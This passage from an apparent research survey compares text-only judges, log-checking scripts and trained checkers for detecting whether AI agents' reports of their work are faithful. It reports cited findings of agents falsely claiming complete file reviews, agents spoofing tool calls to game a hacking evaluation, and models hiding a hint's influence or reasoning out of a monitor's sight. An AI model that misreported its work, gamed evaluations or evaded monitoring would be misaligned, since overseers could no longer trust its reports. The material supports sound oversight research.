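| Phrase absent | 5 | 20 |

The most accurate way to use this phrase is to guess "complied" when it is present, which is right 45 times, and "did not comply" when it is absent, which is right 20 times. That makes 65 correct out of 100, compared with 50 for someone who ignores the text. A one-line search pattern achieves this, and a trillion-parameter model can't improve on it. Uncertainty about compliance starts at one bit, and the phrase removes about 0.09 of it. Shin's proof relies on a standard result, the data processing inequality, under which no further processing can extract more than that 0.09.

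Real replies contain more than one clue, so the quality of the reader does matter. Suppose a second phrase occurs with the same frequencies as the first, and independently of it within both the compliant sessions and the others. The best reader of both phrases guesses "complied" only when both are present, and is right 72.5% of the time. A pattern that searches for the first phrase alone is still right 65% of the time. The text limits how accurate any reader can be, and a better reader can get closer to that limit. The agent can also lower the limit. If training led it to use both phrases in every session, the best reader's accuracy would fall back to 50%.

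Another problem with the proof is that it assumes the residual has the same distribution whatever the text. Shin needs this assumption to get from the definition of the residual to zero mutual information, but the example violates it. When the phrase is present, the best prediction is 0.6, so the residual is either +0.4 or −0.6. When it is absent, the best prediction is 0.2, so the residual is either +0.8 or −0.2. The possible values depend on the text, so the text carries information about the residual.

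The assumption also fails whenever compliance is yes/no and the text is a partial clue. It can then hold only if the text settles every case, or if every text gives the same chance of compliance, which would make text useless. So for yes/no compliance, Shin's proof has to assume that text is uninformative to show that nobody can detect the gap from it. The paper does not raise this objection. Shin does mention a weaker condition, that seeing the text never increases uncertainty about the residual on average, but this is true of any two quantities and adds nothing.

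How much text alone reveals is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between tasks, agents and kinds of text. None of this shows that text-only judges are reliable.

### Raters, judges and scripts on 29 sessions

Shin also had ten volunteers without special expertise sort 29 sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance. Nine saw only text. According to the logs, 15 sessions were compliant, meaning the agent had followed the procedure for at least 90% of the files. The majority of the nine raters identified none of these 15, and agreement among the nine was slight (kappa = 0.130). The tenth rater, who also consulted the logs, placed 51.7% of sessions in one category. That is 15 of the 29, but not necessarily the same 15.

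Six frontier judges that read the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average and 60% at best. Scripts that scored the logs were right at least 95% of the time. People scored lowest and the scripts highest, but the scores aren't directly comparable because each measures something different.

Someone who picked one of the three classes at random would correctly label about five of the 15 compliant sessions, and would miss all 15 only about once in 440 attempts. The raters missed all 15, so they evidently leaned towards calling sessions partial or false. A panel that labelled every session "false compliance" would also score 0 out of 15, while correctly labelling every session that was false. The result therefore gives the raters' sensitivity to compliance but not their specificity.

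Shin compares the judges with random guessing among three classes, which would be right 33% of the time. Always answering "compliant" is a tougher baseline, because it would be right in 15 of 29 sessions, or 52%. The judges' average accuracy was no better than this, so they extracted little information from the replies.

The scripts scored 95% on a version of the task with only two classes, and merging classes removes some errors. If a judge were right on 17 of the 29 sessions and half of its 12 errors confused partial with false compliance, merging those two classes would raise its score from 59% to 79%. The scripts also have an advantage unrelated to reading skill, because this benchmark defines compliance as having the right calls in the log, and the scripts count those calls. Their high score shows that the logging and the scoring rules work.

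The study leaves open whether the replies contained few signals or the readers missed them. Shin accepts that experts might do better, and the paper doesn't include a classifier trained on labelled replies of this kind. Advani's trained classifiers found signals of false success in transcripts that prompted judges missed, so a judge's failure to find a signal doesn't prove that there is none.

### The 32-session comparison

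*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026), the retitled auditor preprint, uses log-based labels for a different comparison, between the auditor and frontier judges on 32 sessions. The judges read a preview of the exchange in which the agent answers follow-up questions about how it worked, and classified each session as compliance or a gap.

| Instrument | Kappa with the log labels |
|---|---|
| Auditor | 0.566 |
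| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus, zero-shot | 0.42 |
| Frontier judge, few-shot | 0.80 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that compliance is invisible in text. All four instruments read text, and their agreement with the log-based labels ranges from moderate to strong. The ceiling on agreement was probably higher here than in the rater study, because there are two classes instead of three and the answers to follow-up questions may contain clues that an ordinary final reply lacks.

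A sample of 32 sessions can show whether an instrument does much better than chance, but it can't establish which is best when their scores differ by only a few sessions. The auditor was right on 26 sessions (81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 91%). One session more or less changes its kappa by about 0.07, so the auditor is roughly one session behind GPT-4o, two ahead of Claude Opus and three behind the few-shot judge. The few-shot result does suggest that a large judge also benefits from labelled examples, which matters because the auditor had hundreds of thousands of them.

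The auditor's score also comes from only one of its fourteen heads, the one labelled "refuse". Shin reports that no other head carried a reliable signal on these sessions. If all fourteen gave random answers, at least one would score this well about 4% of the time, given the class sizes that the published accuracy and kappa imply. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the best of fourteen scores tends to overstate how well that head performs, so a fresh set of sessions would probably give a lower figure.

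An earlier version of the preprint reported the auditor's kappa of 0.566 alongside a kappa of 0.074 for all ten human raters. Shin notes that these are different measures, and the difference is large enough to mislead. The auditor's kappa measures its agreement with the log, while the raters' kappa measures their agreement with one another, which would be perfect even if all ten believed a false report.

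Agreement among raters can also understate how accurate each rater is. Suppose two raters each match the log in 75% of cases, with two equally common classes and independent errors. Each has a kappa of 0.5 with the log. They are both right or both wrong in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, so their kappa with each other is only 0.25. In this simple setting, the kappa between raters is the square of each rater's kappa with the log. A panel kappa of 0.13 could therefore come from raters who each had a kappa of 0.36 with the log. Shin's raters may have done much worse than that, as the 0 out of 15 suggests, but we can't determine that from their kappa.

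### How a text-only auditor could score 90.7%

The auditor preprint conflicts with *The Compliance Gap*, in which Shin argues that nobody can detect the gap from text. The auditor receives only an utterance, yet its "faithful" head is right on 90.7% of held-out items. Shin even presents the auditor as "reading what the text-only panel cannot".

The theorem allows text to be informative, so there is no contradiction. But it would be surprising if a model with 146 million parameters could detect from text what nine people and six frontier judges missed, so we should check what the 90.7% measures.

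The labels are one likely explanation. The first version of the preprint attributed them to three trained raters, but according to the later account, a program generated the examples and assigned each label in advance from the scenario's specification. When a language model writes an unfaithful statement because the specification calls for one, the statement may be vaguer or more emphatic than a faithful one, and a classifier can learn that difference. An agent that misreports its work to a real user is not following such a specification, so its statements may not show this difference. The label reflects how a text was produced rather than what an agent did, which is the problem of exposure again.

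The test items also resembled the training data more than necessary, because Shin held out individual items rather than all the items written by particular models. The auditor had therefore been trained on text from every model in the test.

The 32 sessions provide a direct check because their labels come from logs. The "faithful" head, which had scored 90.7%, gave no reliable signal on them. The "refuse" head, the best of the fourteen, still fell from 89.9% on held-out items to 81.2%. These results would be expected if much of the held-out accuracy came from how the examples were made.

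The comparison with the human panel is weaker still, because the panel and the "faithful" head classified different items using different kinds of label. Shin acknowledges this and leaves a comparison on a common set for later. Running the auditor on the 29 sessions the raters saw would be an easy first step.

### Giving the same reader the record

The cleanest test of the access argument uses the same judge and varies the evidence it receives. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports such a test on AI scientist systems, which run experiments and write up the results without human help. The study used a language model to look for four flaws, such as choosing easy benchmarks or selecting results by their test scores. When the model had only the system's finished paper, its accuracy was 51%, about the same as chance, and its F1 score was 0.48. Adding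 the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74% and its F1 to 0.75.

In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a system replaced the dataset it had received with a synthetic one and recorded in its log that it did so for faster prototyping. The paper didn't mention the substitution, so a better reader of the paper wouldn't have helped. Luo and colleagues were studying flawed research in general, and not every flaw they looked for is a false account of the system's own work. Still, their result is independent of Shin's, and the gain of 23 percentage points came from access alone.

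Shin mentions a preliminary result that supports this. A classifier with 146 million parameters that read tool-call logs was right on 98.3% of 288 sessions. The auditor, which is the same size but reads text, was right on 81.2% of 32 sessions. The two were tested on different sessions, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of how much the logs improve accuracy.

Evidence suggests that newer agents' claims about coverage are a poor guide to what they read. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reached every file in 366 of 1,140 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in another 409. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of the 775 claims would be true. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

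Among runs that left files unread, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports within either the Claude or the GPT family. The false claims also hid real failures, as agents that overclaimed missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that reached every file.

Omissions are even harder to detect from text alone, because the report may contain no false sentence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), independent logs recorded 62 trials in which agents ran code planted under a trusted module's name. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the problem, and 3 of those falsely denied that the code had run.

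### What a log-checking script can and cannot do

A script gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by confident prose, but its accuracy depends on a carefully written rule. Smyth and colleagues' script counts a file as read if a tool returned at least one line found only in that file. Naming the file in a command isn't enough, but printing its contents with a bulk command counts, as do reads by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent can start. The rule is deliberately lenient. Among runs that counted as reading every file, 18% had read less than half of the lines.

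The judge that interprets the reports in that study receives the script's findings but not the log. This is a sensible split because the judge only has to work out what the agent claimed, without guessing what happened.

Other studies need more interpretation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined customer-service agents on a benchmark that checks whether the agent reached the right final state. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation of some kind. Scripts counted turns and tool calls, but someone or something had to interpret the agent's messages to tell whether it had described the refund policy correctly or claimed an action it never took. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the policy and the full transcripts and asked it to judge.

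Many of these violations were broken rules rather than false reports, so the range overstates the problem for behavioural faithfulness. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents tested, which could have biased the comparison between models. The researchers checked 131 cases by hand, but most of the verdicts came from a large judge, which needed the log to reach them.

Even a simple comparison between a report and a log requires putting both in the same terms. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent's plan, report and log using the same six action types before comparing them. Converting tool calls to these types is mostly mechanical, but a sentence such as "I went through the configuration" has to be interpreted, either by a small classifier or by a judge. It is an open question which of them does this better, and even a perfect log wouldn't settle it.

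Logs can also be wrong. Smyth and colleagues cite a case reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to game a hacking evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A script that treated those transcripts as accurate would have counted actions that never took place, so it matters that tool calls are recorded where the agent can't tamper with them.

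Some conduct involves no tool calls. When a companion chatbot presents flattery as its honest opinion, the reply is itself the conduct, so there is no separate record of actions to compare it with.

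## Classifiers and judges applied to the same written reasoning

Researchers cannot use logs to confirm a model's explanation of how it reached an answer, so they use the hint test, in which they supply the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. A classifier or judge then checks the written reasoning for an acknowledgement that the hint influenced the answer.

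A script can detect the switch by comparing two answers. Checking whether the reasoning contains an acknowledgement of the hint's influence requires reading the text, and researchers have applied both text patterns and large judges to the same reasoning. This check measures chain-of-thought faithfulness, which overlaps with behavioural faithfulness whenever the reasoning includes a claim about what the model did, such as that it worked out the answer independently.

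### Three faithfulness rates for the same cases

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A sycophancy hint is someone's opinion, such as a professor's. A consistency hint is a statement that the model chose a particular answer before. With other hints, the answer appears in the question's metadata or in grading code, or is presented as improperly obtained information.

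The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A few of these switches may be accidental, since any change to a prompt can change an answer. In the study of measurement that accompanies *Lie to Me*, Young scored all 10,276 with three instruments:

- The 38 text patterns counted a case as faithful if the reasoning matched any of them. They gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
- The patterns plus a panel gave 82.6%. Three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash) voted on every case that no pattern had matched.
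- Claude Sonnet 4, prompted as a judge, read every case and gave 69.7%. This cost $48.99, or about half a cent per case.

The panel could only raise the faithfulness rate, because it reviewed only "unfaithful" verdicts and reversed about 830 of them. Any reasoning that the patterns had wrongly marked "faithful" stayed in the total. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, so it could have missed an admission near the end of a long passage.

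The patterns and Claude Sonnet 4 are less than five percentage points apart overall, which looks like decent agreement between the smallest instrument and a large one. The results for individual models show much bigger differences:

| Model tested | Patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
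| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful of the 12 models according to the patterns plus panel, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third in Claude Sonnet 4's ranking. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Nemotron's low score on patterns alone seems to be mostly due to its wording, because the panel found admissions in nearly half of the cases that the patterns had missed. A fixed list of phrases can therefore make a model look evasive when it just words its admissions unusually.

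The choice of instrument also changes which hints models seem to acknowledge most often. In *Lie to Me*, Young reports that models acknowledge consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%) least often, which matches Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. With the patterns plus panel, the rate for sycophancy hints is 97.3%, the highest of the five kinds of hint in the measurement study.

Results also depend on which text the instrument is applied to. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Length may explain some of the difference, since a short answer has less room to mention anything.

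### Mention and dependence

The instruments disagree so much on sycophancy because the text patterns check only whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 requires the reasoning to treat the hint as a reason for the answer. In one of Young's examples, a model mentions that the professor suggested B, then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." A text pattern matches the mention of the professor and marks the case as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 marks it as unfaithful because the reasoning presents the professor's view as incidental.

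Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. Dependence is the better standard for judging whether the explanation is true. The model gave a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B through its own analysis is probably false. A mention may be enough if we want to know whether the reasoning would alert a human overseer, because the overseer would see that the professor's opinion may have influenced the answer.

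A stricter standard doesn't always give a lower rate, though. Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to be stricter than the patterns plus panel, but it gave a higher faithfulness rate on metadata hints. In one case, a model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". No pattern matched the phrase, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified it as an implicit reference to the metadata hint.

We can also use Young's counts to check how much of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness. If one instrument labels far more cases faithful than the other, they must disagree on some cases, which limits how high their kappa can be. Young's paper does not give this limit, so we calculated it for the last column below.

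| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 0.91 |

On sycophancy hints, kappa is only 0.06, but that is about as high as it could be given how many cases each instrument classified as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 1,097 cases as faithful, and the patterns plus panel agreed on 1,095 of them. Almost all the disagreements are cases that only the patterns plus panel classified as faithful, so Claude Sonnet 4 applies the stricter standard.

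For grader hints, by contrast, the overall rates differ by only 2.9 points, and Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters there. But the two instruments disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases. In 313 of these, only the patterns plus panel classified the reasoning as faithful, and in 230 only Claude Sonnet 4 did, so most of the disagreement cancels out in the overall rates. A difference in strictness alone would push the verdicts in one direction, so disagreement in both directions means that at least one instrument makes mistakes or that their standards differ in some other way.

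We can't tell from this study whether the small or the large instrument is more accurate, because they measured different targets, as with exposure and manifestation in the auditor comparison, and Young had no human labels to score them against. Labelling all 10,276 cases would be expensive but isn't necessary. The patterns plus panel and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict on 7,508 cases, so only the other 2,768 can show which is more accurate. People could label a random few hundred of those under one stated standard.

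### Two judges checked against human labels

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the hint test on small open-weight models and used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with roughly 20 billion parameters, to judge the reasoning. They prompted it to look for an explicit statement that the hint had influenced the answer, which is the dependence standard. To check their judges against people, they labelled 100 cases by hand and scored gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o against those labels. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

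| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Real admissions found, out of 16 | 5 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 84 | 9 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Share of cases called faithful (people: 16%) | 14% | 5% |

Neither judge was good at the task, although GPT-4o looks much better on precision. An instrument that always answered "no admission" would have been right 84% of the time, more often than gpt-oss-20b and in only three fewer cases than GPT-4o. Both judges missed at least 11 of the 16 real admissions. GPT-4o did better only because it raised fewer false alarms, and it found one fewer admission than gpt-oss-20b.

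The seven-case difference in accuracy may not be significant either. It is significant by McNemar's test only if the judges disagreed on at most 12 of the 100 cases, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they did.

Researchers usually run the hint test to estimate how often a model's reasoning is faithful, and the last row of the table shows that the more accurate instrument gave the worse estimate. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than gpt-oss-20b, but nearly all of them were misses, so its estimate was 5%, compared with the 16% that people found. gpt-oss-20b's 9 false alarms nearly cancelled its 11 misses, so its estimate was 14%. This cancellation is partly luck and could fail on another set of cases. It's better to measure both error rates on a labelled sample and correct the estimate for them.

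These two judges differ in size but were given the same target, so the comparison is cleaner than Young's. But both are general models well behind the current frontier, and neither was trained on labelled examples of admissions. Zaman and Srivastava also used a simple text check as a safeguard, repeating their main analyses on only the cases where the reasoning contained no hint-related wording. The overall trends held. A text check is good at this because it only has to establish that certain words are absent.

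### What a missing admission means

Zaman and Srivastava argue more broadly that the hint test is too harsh. At least 80% of cases failed it for every combination of small model, dataset and hint, but in their view reasoning can omit a hint because it is incomplete rather than false. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread across the whole network, so it always leaves things out.

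To test this, they generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers admitted the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance reached about 90% at *k* = 16 when the hint was a professor's opinion. This is weaker support than it appears, because in the single-answer test the judge found admissions in 17–20% of this model's cases, depending on the dataset. If every question had a 17% chance per answer, 16 answers would include at least one admission 95% of the time. A user normally sees one answer, and most single answers didn't admit the hint.

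The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. On the hand-labelled sample, gpt-oss-20b wrongly found an admission in 9 of 84 cases. If such errors occurred at random at that rate, a set of 16 answers containing no admissions would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The judge found almost no admissions under the other kinds of hint, so its false alarms probably came mostly from professor hints, where the increase with *k* is largest.

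Zaman and Srivastava also used two purpose-built tests that don't need a reader, since a script can compare the model's answers. One replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the other trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. By these tests, many of the explanations that failed the hint test had contributed to the model's answer. On one dataset, replacing the reasoning changed Gemma's answer in 531 of the 1,181 cases that had failed the hint test.

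However, reasoning can affect an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. In one of their examples, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. The reasoning probably helped the model reach the hinted answer, but it didn't mention the hint, so a reader would think a point about the question had persuaded the model. It's fair to defend reasoning as incomplete when it only leaves out the hint, but not when it also attributes the answer to an independent analysis that didn't decide it.

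Neither a list of phrases nor a judge looking for admissions would catch the electrical path. A reader could notice only that the step is strained, and would need to understand the question to do so.

### Judging individual steps

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured how well three large judges detect a reasoning step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. It used 450 solutions to mathematics problems, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the previous ones, so the broken step is known. This is a different sense of faithfulness from behavioural faithfulness, because a chain of valid steps can still be a poor account of what drove the answer.

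In one task, the judges saw a single step with the steps before it and decided whether it followed from them. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to locate the broken step or report that there wasn't one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms. Because the verdicts are yes/no, each AUROC below is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

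| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps: broken ones flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single steps: sound ones flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Single steps: AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Whole solutions: broken ones flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solutions: sound ones flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solutions: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

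DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most broken steps, but it also flagged 29.6% of the sound ones, which puts it last on AUROC. In a 13-step solution with one broken step, it would flag three or four of the 12 sound steps on average, while o4-mini would flag about one.

All three judges did much worse on whole solutions. They reported an error in 40–55% of solutions that people had marked as entirely correct. o4-mini was the best at locating the broken step, but it picked the right one only 68.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of exact matches, at 55.8%.

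Missing steps were even harder for the judges to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges take fluent text as a sign of completeness, much as Advani's judges took a confident closing message as a sign of success. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which could see the full solution and the deleted steps. It was also one of the three judges, so the reference may have favoured it. Even without a reference, though, a rating of 3 is too high for a solution missing most of its middle steps.

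The best judge overall was o4-mini, which Mittal and Arike describe as compact, ahead of the larger general model, GPT-4.1. It was also the only judge they describe as optimised for reasoning, so the result could reflect reasoning before the verdict as much as size.

Mittal and Arike did not test an obvious small competitor, a classifier trained on PRM800K. Their solutions come from this collection of 800,000 human labels on individual reasoning steps, which OpenAI researchers published for training models to score such steps. The classifier would be purpose-built for almost exactly this job. It would also need a test on broken steps from other sources, since it might learn to recognise the style of the model that rewrote the steps.

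### Scoring explanations by prediction

Some researchers test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability, instead of asking the reader whether the explanation is faithful. For example, if a reader predicts 60% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 75% with them, the explanations' score is 15 percentage points. Reasoning that omits the influence of a hint tends to lower the score, because the reader makes wrong predictions about questions with hints.

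The reader's ability ought to matter here. A large model that already predicts 90% of the answers can gain at most 10 points, however good the explanations are, and a very small one may gain nothing because it can't use them. Urban (2026) notes in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* that if small "student" models are trained as the readers, as in an earlier proposal, the score might measure how well the student learns rather than how good the explanation is.

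Urban instead used a prompted judge, the 8-billion-parameter Selene-1-Mini. After seeing a few examples of the model DistilBART's work, the judge read a news article and five summaries and had to pick the one DistilBART wrote. It was right 6.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When it was also given explanations highlighting the sentences or phrases in the article that most influenced DistilBART's summary, its accuracy reached at most 8.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

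The judge scored so far below chance because it chose the summary by Llama 3 8B more than 80% of the time. In one case it correctly described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, then attributed that style to the Llama summary. Selene-1-Mini is itself built on a Llama model, so it may have preferred text like its own. But when the Llama summary was removed, the judge favoured summaries written by people, and its best accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four.

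Urban attributes much of this to a preference for quality, which is plausible because Selene-1-Mini is a specialised instrument built to evaluate responses, not to make predictions. The explanations were also unlikely to help, since the summaries all tended to draw on the same few sentences of the article. Urban tested only one judge at one size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger reader would have used the explanations better. It does suggest that a prediction test can fail because of the reader rather than the explanation.

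### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

All the instruments that read reasoning depend on the model writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training choices affect this, measuring how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Both measures describe the model being monitored, so they don't show whether a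 larger reader, or one that reasons for longer, would catch more.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved without written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that the institute tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

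When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, neither a list of text patterns nor a frontier judge has any reasoning to assess. The script that compares answers with and without the hint could still show that the hint changed the answer, but not whether written reasoning would have acknowledged its influence.

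## Checking answers against source documents

A checker takes a source document and a claim from a model's answer, and decides whether the document supports the claim. It doesn't need to see the model's reasoning. This tests faithfulness to a source rather than behavioural faithfulness, but it provides the best-developed evidence on how small trained checkers compare with large judges, because researchers have often scored both on the same human-labelled claims.

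The usual standard is whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. A claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't cover it, even if the claim is true. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give the example of a transcript in which one speaker says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, and an expert replies that weather is a fair excuse but labour isn't. The claim to check is that airlines call both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The transcript doesn't support this, because the expert accepted the excuse about weather.

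Many of the comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues built from ten datasets and that now includes eleven. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%.

### How a small model matched GPT-4

People had labelled too few real errors to train a checker, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to help create synthetic examples in two ways.

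One way starts from a claim, which a language model splits into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and so supports the claim. Rewriting the document without one of those sentences produces a version that doesn't support the claim.

The other way starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence. The researchers then remove the passage's sentences one at a time and check after each removal whether the remaining text still supports every fact in the summary.

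These methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing dataset about whether one text implies another. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Training data mattered more than model size. The same 770-million-parameter base model scored only 61.4% when trained on 163,000 ANLI examples alone, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million older examples scored 61.0%.

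A small model trained on GPT-4's output could nearly equal GPT-4, probably because its training labels were more accurate than GPT-4's own verdicts on full documents would have been. Making the training data was easier than the test because the missing sentence was already identified, and GPT-4 could check a fact against a few sentences instead of a whole document.

### FaithLens and a 0.6-billion-parameter checker

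In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker that explains its verdicts. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for claims that already had labels. They discarded an example if the verdict contradicted the label, if the explanation didn't raise the probability that the untrained Llama gave the correct label, or if the example didn't help with a varied set of other claims. This cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. They trained the checker on these, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained copy of Llama to the right answer.

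They tested it on about 1,200 claims from twelve datasets, eleven of them from a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens, 8B | 86.4 |

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 30 points, while prompting a Llama fifty times larger instead added fewer than 20. Size made little difference among prompted Qwen 2.5 models, which scored 73.3 with 3 billion parameters, 73.9 with 7 billion and 73.1 with 32 billion.

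FaithLens is effectively tied with GPT-5.2, although Si and colleagues write that it performs better. Its lead is 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,200 claims. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve datasets, and FaithLens's higher average comes mostly from large leads on two, one of meeting summaries and one of single-sentence news summaries. The difference in cost is much clearer, at $0.10 for FaithLens and $15.30 for GPT-5.2 on the whole test.

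A much smaller model can achieve most of a large model's performance. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, trained one copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to split claims into facts and another to check each fact. Both learned to imitate a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which used a strategy from reading-comprehension tests. It first looked for what the document states outright, then checked whether the rest could be inferred. They then trained the small model further on pairs of its own mistakes and the large model's correct answers.

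On LLM-AggreFact, the small model's score rose from 56.3% to 73.6%, compared with 76.3% for its teacher. The routine itself helps a lot, since a 4-billion-parameter model that followed it scored 75.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a plain prompt scored 74.5%.

Much of the small model's improvement, though, depended on training examples that Ye and colleagues had made from LLM-AggreFact's own development data. The first round of training raised its score from 56.3% to 71.3% with those examples, but only to 62.1% without them. Leaving them out also reduced the total amount of training data, which may explain part of the difference.

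### Cleaner labels and worked examples

When two checkers are this close, faulty labels can change which one ranks higher. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from fourteen benchmarks and reviewed by hand the 344 cases in which a large model had produced a convincing argument against the human label. They judged 117 labels wrong and 159 ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. After the clean-up, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1, which had ranked below it, rose to second.

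The way labels were selected for review may favour large judges, although the corrections themselves are likely to be sound because people made the final decisions. A label was reviewed only if a large model disagreed with it, so an error that only MiniCheck had detected would have stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used for this selection from the ranking, but other large models probably disagree with many of the same labels.

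The same study also supports using large judges. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the twelve general models, and o1 with examples scored highest of all. Many results that favour small checkers compare a trained checker with a large judge given no examples.

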